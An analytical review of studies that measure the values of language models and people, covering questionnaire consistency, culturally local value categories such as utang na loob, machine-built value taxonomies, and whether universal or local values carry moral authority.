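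This correlation may be lower because the questionnaire and the situations covered different subjects, and because the free-answer ranking depends on software that found no value in almost half of the answers. When models both rated responses and chose between them for the same situations, the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.73. Rankings from ratings and from free answers had a correlation of 0.43. Models are therefore fairly consistent when the situation and the kind of task stay the same, and less so when either changes. People's questionnaire answers can also differ from their decisions in particular cases, so such a gap is not unique to models.

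The median also doesn't show how much a single model's answers to the same situation can differ. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and finding support. When it had to choose between responses, it consistently preferred a different one, and when it gave its own advice, it suggested consulting a divorce lawyer and making a plan. Averaging the values in these three answers would not have accurately described any of them.

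Chetvergov and colleagues did find some stable behaviour. The ten models that passed all their checks later chose the higher-rated response about 73% of the time, with ties counting as half. All 17 models with enough data for another test preferred their own earlier advice to the alternatives the researchers offered. This could reflect stable values that Schwartz's categories miss, or a preference for the model's own writing style.

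### Stable rankings and shifting scores

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *GYROval* by checking whether models keep the same ranking when their scores change. They tested 20 models on 224 two-option dilemmas based on Inglehart and Welzel's axes. The dilemmas covered seven topics and gave the model one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf or judging someone else's actions. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

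To measure how far the rankings agreed, the researchers used Kendall's W. If *m* conditions each rank *n* models without ties, then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the mean total. If three roles rank model A first, first and second, model B second, third and first, and model C third, second and third, the totals are 4, 6 and 8, so S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and W is 96 / 216, or 0.44. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 1/m, or 0.33 here, when they are random, so the three roles agree only slightly better than chance.

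| What changed | Conditions | Models | W expected by chance | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Topic | 7 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All of these values are clearly above chance, but the scores themselves varied by more than 20% of the scale. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 79.7% of the time when judging another person's behaviour, but only 57.3% when acting as an agent. A model might approve of a nurse who had left for Dublin but be more cautious when handling the application itself. Scores varied by a similar amount across topics, from 54.9% for science to 75.6% for family.

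This helps reconcile *GYROval* with Khan and colleagues, who mostly measured changes in scores. If every model's score shifts by the same amount, their order doesn't change. But the order was stable only at the extremes, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. Models in the middle could move 9 to 14 places, and T-Lite went from 19th to 4th on one axis when its role changed. The W of 0.51 for roles on the sacred–secular axis corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of role rankings.

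A more serious weakness is that Didenko and colleagues didn't swap the two options in the main test. In 91.5% of the dilemmas where they could identify which option counted towards the score, it was the second. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore rank high in every role, topic and language, whatever its values. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details have not survived. In *STONIC*, which did swap the options, the rate at which models chose the first option ranged from 11 percentage points below an even split to 16 above. That range is nearly as wide as the spread of scores in *GYROval*, so some of the ranking's stability could come from models consistently favouring an option because of its position.

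### Sorting 140 statements

A test can prevent some of these habits by making the model rank everything. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority. They used a Q-sort, which allows only a fixed number of statements at each level. Eight had to go in the top group and eight in the bottom one, which made it impossible to agree strongly with everything. The people lived in 22 countries, and their rankings showed three main viewpoints, which the researchers labelled empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability.

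Some models gave almost the same rankings each time, but those rankings had little in common with people's. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated 0.997 with each other, but the relations between statements in its sorts correlated −0.03 with those in the human viewpoints. GPT-5.1's sorts were much less repeatable (0.47) and slightly closer to the human viewpoints (0.11).

The second figure for each model is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues derived the human pattern from differences between people, but the model's pattern from differences between its repeated attempts. Two Qwen models gave the same order every time, so they received no score. A simpler comparison, between a model's average ranking and the human viewpoint it most resembled, gave a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. These correlations are still weak, so the unusual method doesn't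 explain the whole mismatch.

Wording also affected GPT-5.1's rankings. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions, its average rankings before and after correlated only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at the higher temperature, though they ran each paraphrase only three times.

The Q-sort also imposes categories, because Zheng and colleagues organised its statements by Schwartz's 19 values. Each statement had one main label, and two experts checked that the set covered Schwartz's whole circle of values. People and models could order the statements as they liked but not add to them.

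### What local questions would fix

Replacing Hofstede's survey with questions about *utang na loob*, written in Tagalog by Filipino researchers, would leave a model's answers just as open to distortion. The model could still change its answers when the options were reordered, give ratings that failed to predict its advice, or agree with every statement. Didenko and colleagues summarise a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People who agreed with statements worded in one direction tended to disagree with those worded in the opposite direction, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. In models the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81.

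Even if the twenty local questions formed a coherent scale among people in Manila, the developer would still have to check that they form one for the model before adding up its answers.

Dimensions imposed from outside a culture can miss the value in question even when a model's scores are perfectly stable. Two models could both score 0.7 for individualism in every role and language, yet one might tell a nurse that sending money from Dublin could honour her debt to her aunt, while the other tells her she owes her aunt nothing. Questions based on local concepts could distinguish the two models. They would also remove the temptation to label a model "American" because its scores on six dimensions happen to be close to the country's published scores.

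None of these tests compared imported and local categories in the same format, so we don't know whether models would answer local questions more consistently. A developer could find out by writing thirty dilemmas like the nurse's and measuring how often the model favoured the individual, and how often it recognised a debt and suggested a fitting way to repay it. Testing each dilemma with two option orders, three wordings and four roles would take 720 prompts per model. If both scores shifted equally across these versions, the format would be the likely cause. If only the individualism score shifted, the developer would have good reason to suspect the individualism dimension.

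## Whether abstract values predict judgments in concrete situations

A Filipino nurse might give tradition a low rating on Schwartz's questionnaire and still stay in Manila for her aunt's sake. One such decision is weak evidence against Schwartz's theory, because he claims only that general priorities influence many particular choices. But if that influence is very weak, a developer gains little by describing an AI system's values as an abstract ranking. To find out how strong it is, researchers need to compare people's questionnaire answers with their *situated priorities*, the order in which they rank values when judging one concrete case.

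### Collecting situated priorities

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* describes the Re3Culture dataset, which covers both people's abstract values and their judgments in concrete situations. The researchers recruited people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and sampled across age, gender, and region or ethnicity. The main text reports more than 700 participants, but the tables list 924. Participants completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and Hofstede's 2013 survey. The dataset also has 6,402 answers to concrete questions, an average of 12.7 per person, so about 504 people must have answered them. All participants had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded many people like the nurse's aunt.

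For each answer, a participant chose a topic such as family or work and wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave. They then picked a question from a prepared pool, which they could use only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance to their culture's values, distinctiveness and realism. They chose the relevant values from a short list, added any that were missing, ranked them and wrote an answer guided by the ranking. They did this once for what their community expects and again for what they personally think.

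Suppose a nurse in Singapore picked a question about leaving an aunt to take a job abroad. Using the dataset's labels, she might rank "fulfilling responsibility to care for dependents" first, followed by "making your own major life choices" and "ensuring long-term financial security".

### An accuracy of 53%

The researchers had GPT-5.4 assign each label to one of Schwartz's ten values. The nurse's three labels might become benevolence, self-direction and security. The researchers then checked whether the value each person had put first ranked above their other chosen values in that person's questionnaire results. For the nurse, they would check whether benevolence ranked above self-direction and whether it ranked above security.

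Questionnaire answers correctly predicted about 53% of these comparisons, against 50% for a random order. A participant's own profile was more accurate than the profiles of people who had answered very differently. This difference could arise even if the questionnaire captured nothing individual, because most people rank benevolence above power, and a profile very unlike one's own is more likely to reverse that order.

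The 53% can be converted into a correlation. Take the difference between two values in a person's questionnaire scores, and the difference in how much weight the person gives them in a case. If both differences follow bell curves centred on zero and correlate at *r*, they will agree on which value comes first with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For P = 0.53, *r* is about 0.09, which is very weak.

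Priorities also changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20.1% of the weight that participants gave to values, and self-direction 15.3%. In questions about personal life choices, conformity fell to 11.5% and self-direction rose to 36.1%.

Part of this reversal may come from the lists, because the researchers prepared a separate one for each question. A list for a legal question is more likely to include "following laws and established rules", and one for a career question is more likely to include "making your own major life choices". The reversal is also compatible with Schwartz's theory, which requires that people's rank order on a value stay stable across topics. If everyone gives conformity more weight in legal matters, the most conformist person on one topic can still be the most conformist on the other. Re3Culture's data could be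 used to test this, because each person answered questions on different topics.

### How much the method could explain

Twenty-one questions cover ten values, about two each, so the scores contain a lot of random error. GPT-5.4 must also have put some labels under the wrong value, and the appendix on this step includes no check against human judgment. Dividing *r* by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives an estimate of what *r* would be without such errors. The table gives this estimate for several assumed reliabilities.

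| Reliability of both measures | Corrected correlation | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no error) | 0.09 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 66% |

The difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score, so a reliability of 0.4 is more realistic than 0.6. Measurement error of that size would explain about five percentage points. Correcting for measurement error would raise the accuracy to 66% only if both measures were mostly noise.

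The choice of comparisons could matter more than random error. The researchers compared only values that a participant had already picked as relevant. Someone who cares little about tradition may never pick it, as the questionnaire predicts, but the test doesn't count this as a correct prediction. A fairer test would also compare the values people picked with the listed values they didn't pick.

Answers to the questions were also unusually hard to predict, because the researchers kept only questions for which more than one order of values was defensible. In such cases, small details can decide the order. A questionnaire might better predict everyday choices, such as whether to attend a family ceremony. But the researchers also kept only questions that were relevant to Schwartz's theory and three others, which worked in his favour.

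Finally, a general priority should predict an average of many decisions better than a single one. If *r* is the correlation with one case and ρ is the average correlation between a person's cases, the correlation with the average of *k* cases is

r_k = r √k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With r = 0.09, k = 12 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the correlation is about 0.22. That could be useful for comparing large groups, but it would still be a poor predictor of what one nurse will decide.

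The result is therefore strong evidence against using a short values questionnaire to predict someone's view of a particular dilemma. It is weaker evidence against Schwartz's claim about general tendencies, because the researchers did not average each person's answers to test that claim. They reach a similar view, and distinguish the questionnaire's use in describing people and groups from its ability to guide decisions.

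### Where the categories came from

Re3Culture is only partly emic. Members of each community chose the cases and ranked the values, but language models supplied most of the categories. Seven models, many of them while playing members of 22 cultures, produced 544,447 short statements of value, which software grouped into 396 values. Each participant saw up to 12 of these, sometimes with two irrelevant ones added as an attention check.

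One of the most frequent of the 396 labels is "protecting people's dignity and saving face". The administrator in Hwang's example from Taipei might find a hospital bed to save a classmate's face without thinking about anyone's dignity. If he could choose only this label, we could not tell from his answer which of the two he had in mind.

Models also influenced which questions people saw. The candidates came from chat logs, existing datasets and synthetic questions, and GPT-5.2 did much of the filtering. One filter removed questions on which models gave similar answers when they role-played different cultures. This could remove a question on which Japan and South Korea really disagree, if the models' answers didn't reflect the disagreement. Another filter checked whether questions were relevant to the theories of Schwartz, Hofstede, GLOBE and Inglehart. The published algorithm keeps a question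 only if it is relevant to all four, so a dilemma that people in Seoul often argue about would be removed if it fit only three.

Most of Re3Culture is therefore etic in Harris's sense, even though members of each community gave the answers. Its most emic parts are the 21,631 principles that participants wrote themselves and the values they added to the lists, though reviewers sent back principles they thought represented only a very small minority. It would be useful to know how many values participants added, since frequent additions would suggest that the lists fitted badly.

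The participants' selections still contain information that the models could not have supplied. People in Singapore chose questions on religion and questions on politics each about two percentage points more often than the four-community average. The four communities chose arts and traditions at similar rates but differed in which subjects they picked within that topic. A developer who gave every country the same ten questions about "tradition" would miss those differences.

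### Differences within each community

The researchers also compared average questionnaire scores between demographic groups, such as younger and older people in Japan. After centring, scores on the six-point scale differed by an average of 0.306 points per value between two groups within a culture, and by 0.354 between whole cultures. Age, gender, region and ethnicity therefore seem to matter almost as much as culture for how people score.

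The two figures are not quite comparable, because averages from small groups vary more by chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, two groups of 30 people drawn from the same population would differ by about 0.16 on average, and two groups of 200 by about 0.06. Chance does not explain the whole difference, because demographic groups were further from their community's full sample than random subsets were. But the true difference between groups is probably smaller than 0.306. The figure for cultures would probably rise if the study included Norway or Ghana, because three of the four communities share a Confucian history.

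A single average can mislead even when it describes a majority. Oh and colleagues discuss a study in which ChatGPT tended to frame gun control around individual liberty. That position is recognisably American, but many Americans put public safety first, and a model that presented only the liberty view as "American" would misrepresent them.

Language models do not reliably reproduce such variation. When the researchers asked models to play participants from particular demographic groups, the simulated groups differed less from each other than the human groups did. The simulations usually resembled people aged 18 to 44 more closely than older people. They were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants personally valued. If this holds for Filipinos too, a model playing "a typical Filipino nurse" may express the values nurses think their families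 expect of them rather than the nurses' own.

However, the review rules may have exaggerated the difference between personal and community views in the answers to concrete questions. Reviewers failed participants whose two sets of answers were highly similar in more than 80% of cases, so someone who really agreed with their community would have had to revise their answers.

### The same answer for different reasons

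Participants sometimes reached nearly the same conclusion from different values. One question was whether to accept useful exam notes from a classmate who expects a favour later that you may be unable to do. Two people in China, describing what their community expects, both advised against simply accepting. One ranked sincere gratitude first and keeping promises second. The other chose only being fair and not taking advantage of others.

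The two people would probably disagree if the classmate said that no favour was necessary. The person concerned with fairness might then feel free to accept the notes, while the person concerned with gratitude might still feel indebted. A benchmark that recorded only their original answers would not have distinguished between them.

The researchers found such pairs by searching for similar answers with dissimilar rankings, so the examples show that this happens but not how often. Participants ranked their values before writing, but they may already have known what they wanted to say, so the rankings may partly be justifications. A language model judged 95.3% of the answers to be consistent with the values behind them, but reviewers had already sent back answers that seemed to follow a lower-ranked value. The model still accepted 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values without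 changing the answers, so many answers evidently fit more than one order of the same values.

Training on people's preferences between replies obscures their reasons even more. The researchers examined users' feedback on 775 conversations with models about values or controversial topics, taken from an earlier dataset, PRISM. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values as a reason for preferring a reply, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Users did not cite agreement steadily more often when the two replies differed more in the values they expressed. If the nurse prefers a reply that tells her to go to Dublin, she may just like how clearly it explains Irish visas.

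### Thick evaluation

Re3Culture places people in a situation but mostly gives them the terms for judging it. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) let participants use their own terms. They borrow the word "thick" from Ryle and Geertz.

Qadri and colleagues recruited 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India for a study of generated images, with help from local partners who knew which social differences mattered there. Each participant wrote prompts based on their own experience, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images, and participants commented on them alone before discussing them in four-hour workshops. The researchers left "good representation" undefined because they wanted to learn what participants meant by it.

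Accuracy was only one of many criteria. Oh and colleagues, who support the approach, mention two others from the study: whether an iconic element is missing, and whether an image's cultural symbols fit together. Participants also worked out what they wanted from an image by talking to one another and responding to how the wider society talks about their cultures. A fixed skin-tone scale, a common measure of diversity, would have missed much of this. In some places, people may not consider skin tone an important distinction.

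A similar study of values could show several replies to nurses and their older relatives and ask what is wrong with each. They might find a reply insulting if it calculates how many euros would settle the debt, even if it correctly identifies *utang na loob*. Researchers could then add "treats the debt as a bill" to their criteria and check it with other families. This remains a proposal, because we cannot infer how people would judge moral advice from how 37 people judged pictures. Qadri and colleagues want to combine thick evaluations with conventional measurements, which are easier to repeat.

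*CURE* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Instead of asking whether a model endorses a value, it uses four kinds of scenario that call for reasoning in a social context, and it scores both free-form and multiple-choice answers. The fixed scenarios make it possible to compare models but limit what participants could teach the researchers. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) makes the related proposal that a model's reasons be assessed separately from its conclusion. It cites a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which more comprehensive analysis by models did not make their predicted outcomes more accurate. Similarly, a model could give the nurse good advice for bad reasons, and might then give her bad advice if one fact changed.

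### Adapting English dilemmas

Developers often test moral reasoning in other languages by translating English dilemmas, so a Korean reader may have to judge a quarrel over Thanksgiving dinner. To avoid this, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MCLASH in *MET*. They had a language model adapt 345 long English situations for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. For example, Amazon might become the Korean company Naver. Native speakers checked and revised the results, and the researchers discarded situations that did not suit a culture. The six versions contain 1,852 situations.

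Each situation comes with five descriptions of a character's values. In one situation, an American fire chief wrongly believes he can take wood from trees that off-duty firefighters cut down. One description says the character cares about ethical conduct in public service but also about forgiving honest mistakes. A model has to decide whether this character would find it acceptable to punish the chief, and the correct answer is "ambiguous" because the character holds values on both sides.

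MCLASH therefore assumes that someone's values determine their judgment, so it cannot test whether they do. It can show whether a model follows values that the test has already described. This is much easier than predicting a judgment from answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, because the descriptions directly concern the considerations in dispute.

Lee and colleagues also tried to improve models' answers by letting the models choose from 37 theories and methods of reasoning, including Schwartz's values and Hofstede's dimensions. They tested three small models, using a score out of 100 that weights the three possible answers equally.

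| Model | No theories | Theories in the prompt | Theories and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

Adding the theories to the prompt had little effect on two models and made the third worse, while training improved all three. In a further test, Qwen3-4B scored 61.4 with the training but without the theories, so the theories accounted for only about a third of its gain. Much larger models might use the theories better.

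Different theories helped in different languages. Contractarianism, which bases morality on agreement, improved the Korean and Chinese answers, and Lee and colleagues connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But the character's description had already fixed the correct answer, so the improvement is evidence of what helps a model read descriptions in Korean, not of how Koreans reason. Another result also fits poorly with a cultural explanation. Training in Korean or Hindi, which have similar word order, improved answers in the other language by 2.1 points. Training in Chinese improved the Korean answers by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean made the Chinese answers slightly worse.

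The adaptation was an example of what Enriquez called indigenisation from without. The model had instructions to change names, institutions and events but to preserve the human values at stake in each decision. Native speakers could correct a situation or help to rule it out, but they could not add one. The Chinese version lost 81 of the original 345 situations. A dilemma about a lasting debt to an aunt could appear in the Malay or Korean version only if the English original already contained something similar.

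## Whether value categories can be extracted from text by machine

Interviewing speakers of many languages, as the South African team did, is slow. Language models can label hundreds of thousands of conversations, so they could collect local value categories much faster. Whether these categories are really local depends on where the labels come from.

### The psycho-lexical method

Much of this research automates the *psycho-lexical method*, which psychologists have used to study personality and values. Researchers collect words for values from a language's dictionaries and thesauruses. They remove synonyms, ambiguous words and words that few people know, then ask people to rate how important each remaining value is to them or to someone they know. Finally, they run a factor analysis on the ratings.

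The method assumes that a community has a word for whatever matters to it. *From Affect to Values* credits the psychologist Lewis Goldberg with a more careful version, in which more significant characteristics are *more likely* to be expressed in language. The Tagalog term *utang na loob* fits this well. But the existence of a word doesn't show that the value still matters, since dictionaries also preserve words for values that hardly anyone still holds, such as "chivalry". A value may also lack a dictionary entry of its own because speakers express it with a phrase, a proverb or, as Enriquez argued for Tagalog, a prefix.

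Schwartz started from a theory instead, and the two approaches came into conflict when Boele de Raad and colleagues compared value words from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz dismissed most of the problems they had found with his approach and pointed out links between their results and his theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues replied in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (2017) by comparing how well each approach covers the whole range of values. Collecting value words from a dictionary can turn up values that no theorist thought of, but it doesn't explain why any two of them conflict.

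### ValueLex

In 2024 Biedma and colleagues applied the method to language models in a project called ValueLex. They gave models prompts such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system" and collected 745 different values. They treated values as related if models often listed them in the same answer.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* that a model asked directly may not reveal all the values that shape its advice. They found nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism among the 745. They also doubted that appearing in the same list shows that two values are correlated, because the relations ValueLex found mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle. The last objection is odd because they think language models need a value system of their own, and a departure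 from the human circle might have been a discovery.

### The generative approach

Ye and colleagues automated every step of the psycho-lexical method. They started with text written by models, including advice to users and answers from a safety dataset, and added ValueLex's list. One model broke the text into short statements, such as "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects", and another named the values behind them. This produced 1,183 different values. Software then removed the less frequent value from each pair with similar meanings, which left 123.

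To measure these values, the researchers generated one advice request per value. They gave all 123 requests to 33 models, running each model under 21 instructions. Each combination of model and instruction counted as a "subject", for a total of 693 subjects and about 85,000 answers. Another model scored the values in each answer. The researchers then grouped the values into five factors using principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis.

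| Factor | Values with high loadings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity (0.89), empathy (0.89), teamwork (0.87) | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge (0.81), boldness (0.80), stability (−0.70) | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism (0.71), order (0.69), responsibility (0.68) | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence (0.60), impact (0.53), proactivity (0.46) | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity (0.71), evidence-based (0.65), logic (0.62) | 0.72 |

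These factors are less independent of Schwartz than they look. Of the 21 instructions given to the model, 19 were to desire one of Schwartz's 19 values, a different one each time. The other two were to be a helpful assistant and to care about animals. A model told to want an exciting life will probably favour challenge, boldness and adventure together, so the instructions may have created some of the correlations found in the analysis. Risk-taking correlates −0.78 with Schwartz's security and 0.60 with self-direction, which closely resembles his opposition between conservation and openness to change. Some of the text also came from *ValueBench* (2024), a test built from psychologists' existing questionnaires.

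Goldberg's assumption is also harder to defend for models than for people. Human communities develop words for what matters in their dealings with one another, but language models learned their words from people. Models may often write "teamwork" only because their training text and users mention it often.

### The comparison with Schwartz

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with two versions of Schwartz's system, one with four broad values and one with ten. They tested how well each system fitted the measurements and how well it predicted which of two models would score higher on a safety test.

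| Test | Five factors | Schwartz's four | Schwartz's ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit (CFI, higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Picking the safer model | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

The five factors did better on the first measure of fit and slightly worse on the second. None of the three systems fits well. By comparison, Schwartz's questionnaire reached a CFI of about 0.94 or more in the 49-group study before the researchers required equal loadings. The comparison also favoured the new system, because Ye and colleagues had removed values that didn't load clearly on their factors. Software assigned the measured values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning, so bad assignments could explain part of his system's poor fit.

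In a third test, the researchers trained a model towards a target profile in each system. Training with the five factors gave slightly better scores than training with Schwartz's ten values for helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13) and harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40). Together, the three tests are modest evidence that categories fitted to language models describe them better than categories designed for people.

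Ye and colleagues also checked whether their list covered the values in 512 real conversations between people and models. On average, software found 47.6 of the 123 values in each conversation, which suggests that it applied the labels generously. The check also couldn't reveal a missing value, because the software looked only for values on the list.

Other researchers still use Schwartz's ten values, as *Do LLMs Have Values?* did in September 2026.

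### Values in the Wild

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took 700,000 conversations between people and Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labeled each value it found in those conversations in one to four words. It found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies and 2,483 in users' messages.

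Software grouped the values in Claude's replies by meaning, and the researchers edited the names of the groups. The top level has five categories: practical (31.4% of all occurrences), epistemic (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). Epistemic values concern knowledge and reasoning. The number five was the researchers' choice, not a finding. They asked for four levels with five categories at the top, and the software aimed to shrink the list by the same factor at each step:

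(5 / 3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

That gives targets of about 380, 44 and 5 categories. The actual numbers were 266, 26 and 5, probably because the software also merged duplicates. If the researchers had asked for eight top-level categories, they would have got roughly eight from the same data.

The individual labels show in more detail how values depend on the situation. "Healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often when users wanted relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. The taxonomy also separates "patient autonomy" from "team autonomy", which a single score for self-direction would combine. Most labels, including "filial piety", were rare.

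### Whose categories these are

Users influenced the categories less than one would expect from the number of conversations. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues recorded a user's values only if the user stated them. The Filipino nurse didn't state a value in her question, so the labelling model might record "none", although a Tagalog speaker would recognise *utang na loob*. This method can easily miss values that people take for granted. The privacy rules also removed any label that came from only one or a few conversations, which would affect the concepts of small communities most.

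The labelling model had more influence because it chose the words. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it. "Helpfulness" was the most common label for Claude's replies, at 23.4% of conversations, but we'd also expect accurate labels to show this, since Claude is trained to help. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) points out that particular groups of people write the principles used to train such models, so the models may reflect those groups' perspectives. Those perspectives could also affect how a model labels values. Researchers could have models from several companies label the same conversations, but agreement would be only weak evidence of accuracy, since the models probably learned from much of the same text.

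The methods also rely on English. Ye and colleagues studied only English. Huang and colleagues included other languages but summarised every value in English, which they acknowledge may underrepresent other cultures. *TaxCE* (2026), a general method for building taxonomies from text, first translates everything into one language, so later steps cannot recover distinctions lost in translation.

When two values are close in meaning, keeping only the more frequent one has a similar effect. Suppose "gratitude" appears 400 times and "lasting debt to a benefactor" three times. If the software classifies them as similar enough, it will delete the second, even if all three cases came from the only three Filipino families in the data.

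These limitations matter less if the aim is to describe how a model behaves. English labels may be adequate for monitoring whether Claude has become more cautious, but they are worse for working out what Filipino or Egyptian users value.

### Riba and gharar

Huang and colleagues built their taxonomy from observed conversations partly to reduce cultural bias, and they don't claim that it is emic. One of their published examples shows that categories taken from people's conversations aren't necessarily the categories those people use.

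The example comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user wanted proof that foreign-exchange trading is *haram* (forbidden in Islam). The chatbot replied that scholars disagree, and that some permit such trading if it avoids *riba* (interest) and *gharar* (uncertainty), among other things. The labelling model described the user's values as "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". Its labels for the reply included "religious respect" and "deference to expertise".

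All these labels are reasonable, but none distinguishes *riba* from *gharar*. Suppose a broker stops charging interest on trades held overnight. Someone who objected only to *riba* might now accept the trade, while someone who objected to *gharar* would still refuse it. "Islamic law adherence" describes both people, before and after the change. It would also describe someone asking about the rules of fasting. The label therefore fails the kind of substitution test linguists use to find phonemes, although in Harris's terms it is an accurate etic description.

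The chatbot did make the distinction, which was lost only when another model summarised the conversation in a few English words. The example therefore shows a problem with this way of labelling, but it doesn't rule out using machines. A developer could ask for longer labels, keep important words in the original language and record which changes to the facts would alter the user's view.

### From one set of conversations to twenty languages

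In July 2026 Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reported a larger study based on the same labels. Researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. They reduced the results to four axes, including warmth versus rigor. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigor in English and Russian.

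The four axes account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, after the researchers controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user values.

In 2025 the 339 categories summarised the values Claude found in one set of conversations. In 2026 the researchers applied the same categories to every language, so a value that only Hindi speakers distinguish could affect the results only if it resembled one of them. Although the categories began as labels for real conversations, they are an imposed etic until someone tests them in each language.

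According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic researchers reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining differences between languages. A translation test can show whether Claude labels the same content consistently, but not whether Hindi speakers would divide up that content in the same way.

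### What speakers would need to confirm

Huang and colleagues had six reviewers examine the labels for 80 conversations, and the labels for Claude's values matched the reviewers' judgment in 98.8% of cases. The reviewers considered which values they would have named, then checked whether the model's labels covered them. They could easily approve a label like "Islamic law adherence" because it is accurate. The researchers also did not measure how much the reviewers agreed with one another.

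A stronger test would have speakers of a language sort conversations before they see any labels. Suppose ten Tagalog speakers read pairs of messages about family obligations and agree that 100 pairs involve different concerns. If the taxonomy gives both messages the same label in 60 of those pairs, it merges concerns that the speakers distinguish. The researchers would also count the pairs that the speakers consider alike but the taxonomy labels differently.

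The speakers would then name the values themselves, in Tagalog, so researchers could find any that the taxonomy lacks. Older and younger speakers should do this separately, since the two groups' answers may differ as much from each other as from the machine's output.

None of these projects has reported such a test. The Re3Culture researchers came closer by letting participants add missing values, but only after showing them lists produced by language models. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what kinds of variation users of different languages want. Asking them would also require conversations that people are allowed to read, and users who agree to share a conversation about a debt to a relative may not be typical of people with such debts.

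## Whether universal or local values have moral authority

Even if Tagalog speakers checked every word of a list of Filipino values, the list would only record what they value. Moving from that record to advice requires a moral premise. An argument for a universal value might go:

1. Nearly everyone, in every culture, ranks loyalty to family highly.
2. People should act on whatever nearly everyone ranks highly.
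3. So people should act on loyalty to family.

Surveys and ethnographies can support the claim that everyone holds a value, but not the conclusion that everyone ought to follow it. The same limit applies to arguments for a local value, which start from what people in one culture hold. The rule that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone is called Hume's law, after the philosopher David Hume.

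Slavery is a problem for both versions of the second step. *Remarks Before the Commission on Unalienable Rights*, a speech to a US government panel, cites the universal rejection of slavery as evidence of a consensus on human rights. But for much of history, many societies considered slavery normal. If agreement made a practice right, slavery would have been right until people changed their minds.

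A more careful universalist would treat agreement across cultures as evidence that a value is right, like matching testimony from independent witnesses. But agreement is evidence only if people's approval of the value depends on whether it is right. Curry and his colleagues explain the wide approval of deference to superiors by its usefulness for cooperation, and people could approve of deference for that reason even if it were often wrong.

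### The statement of 1947

In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits sent a critical paper to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. In a letter quoted in Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary*, Herskovits told Clyde Kluckhohn, the president of the American Anthropological Association, that he had revised the paper so that it could go to the UN in the Association's name. The revised paper became the Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). Kluckhohn later led the values study in New Mexico.

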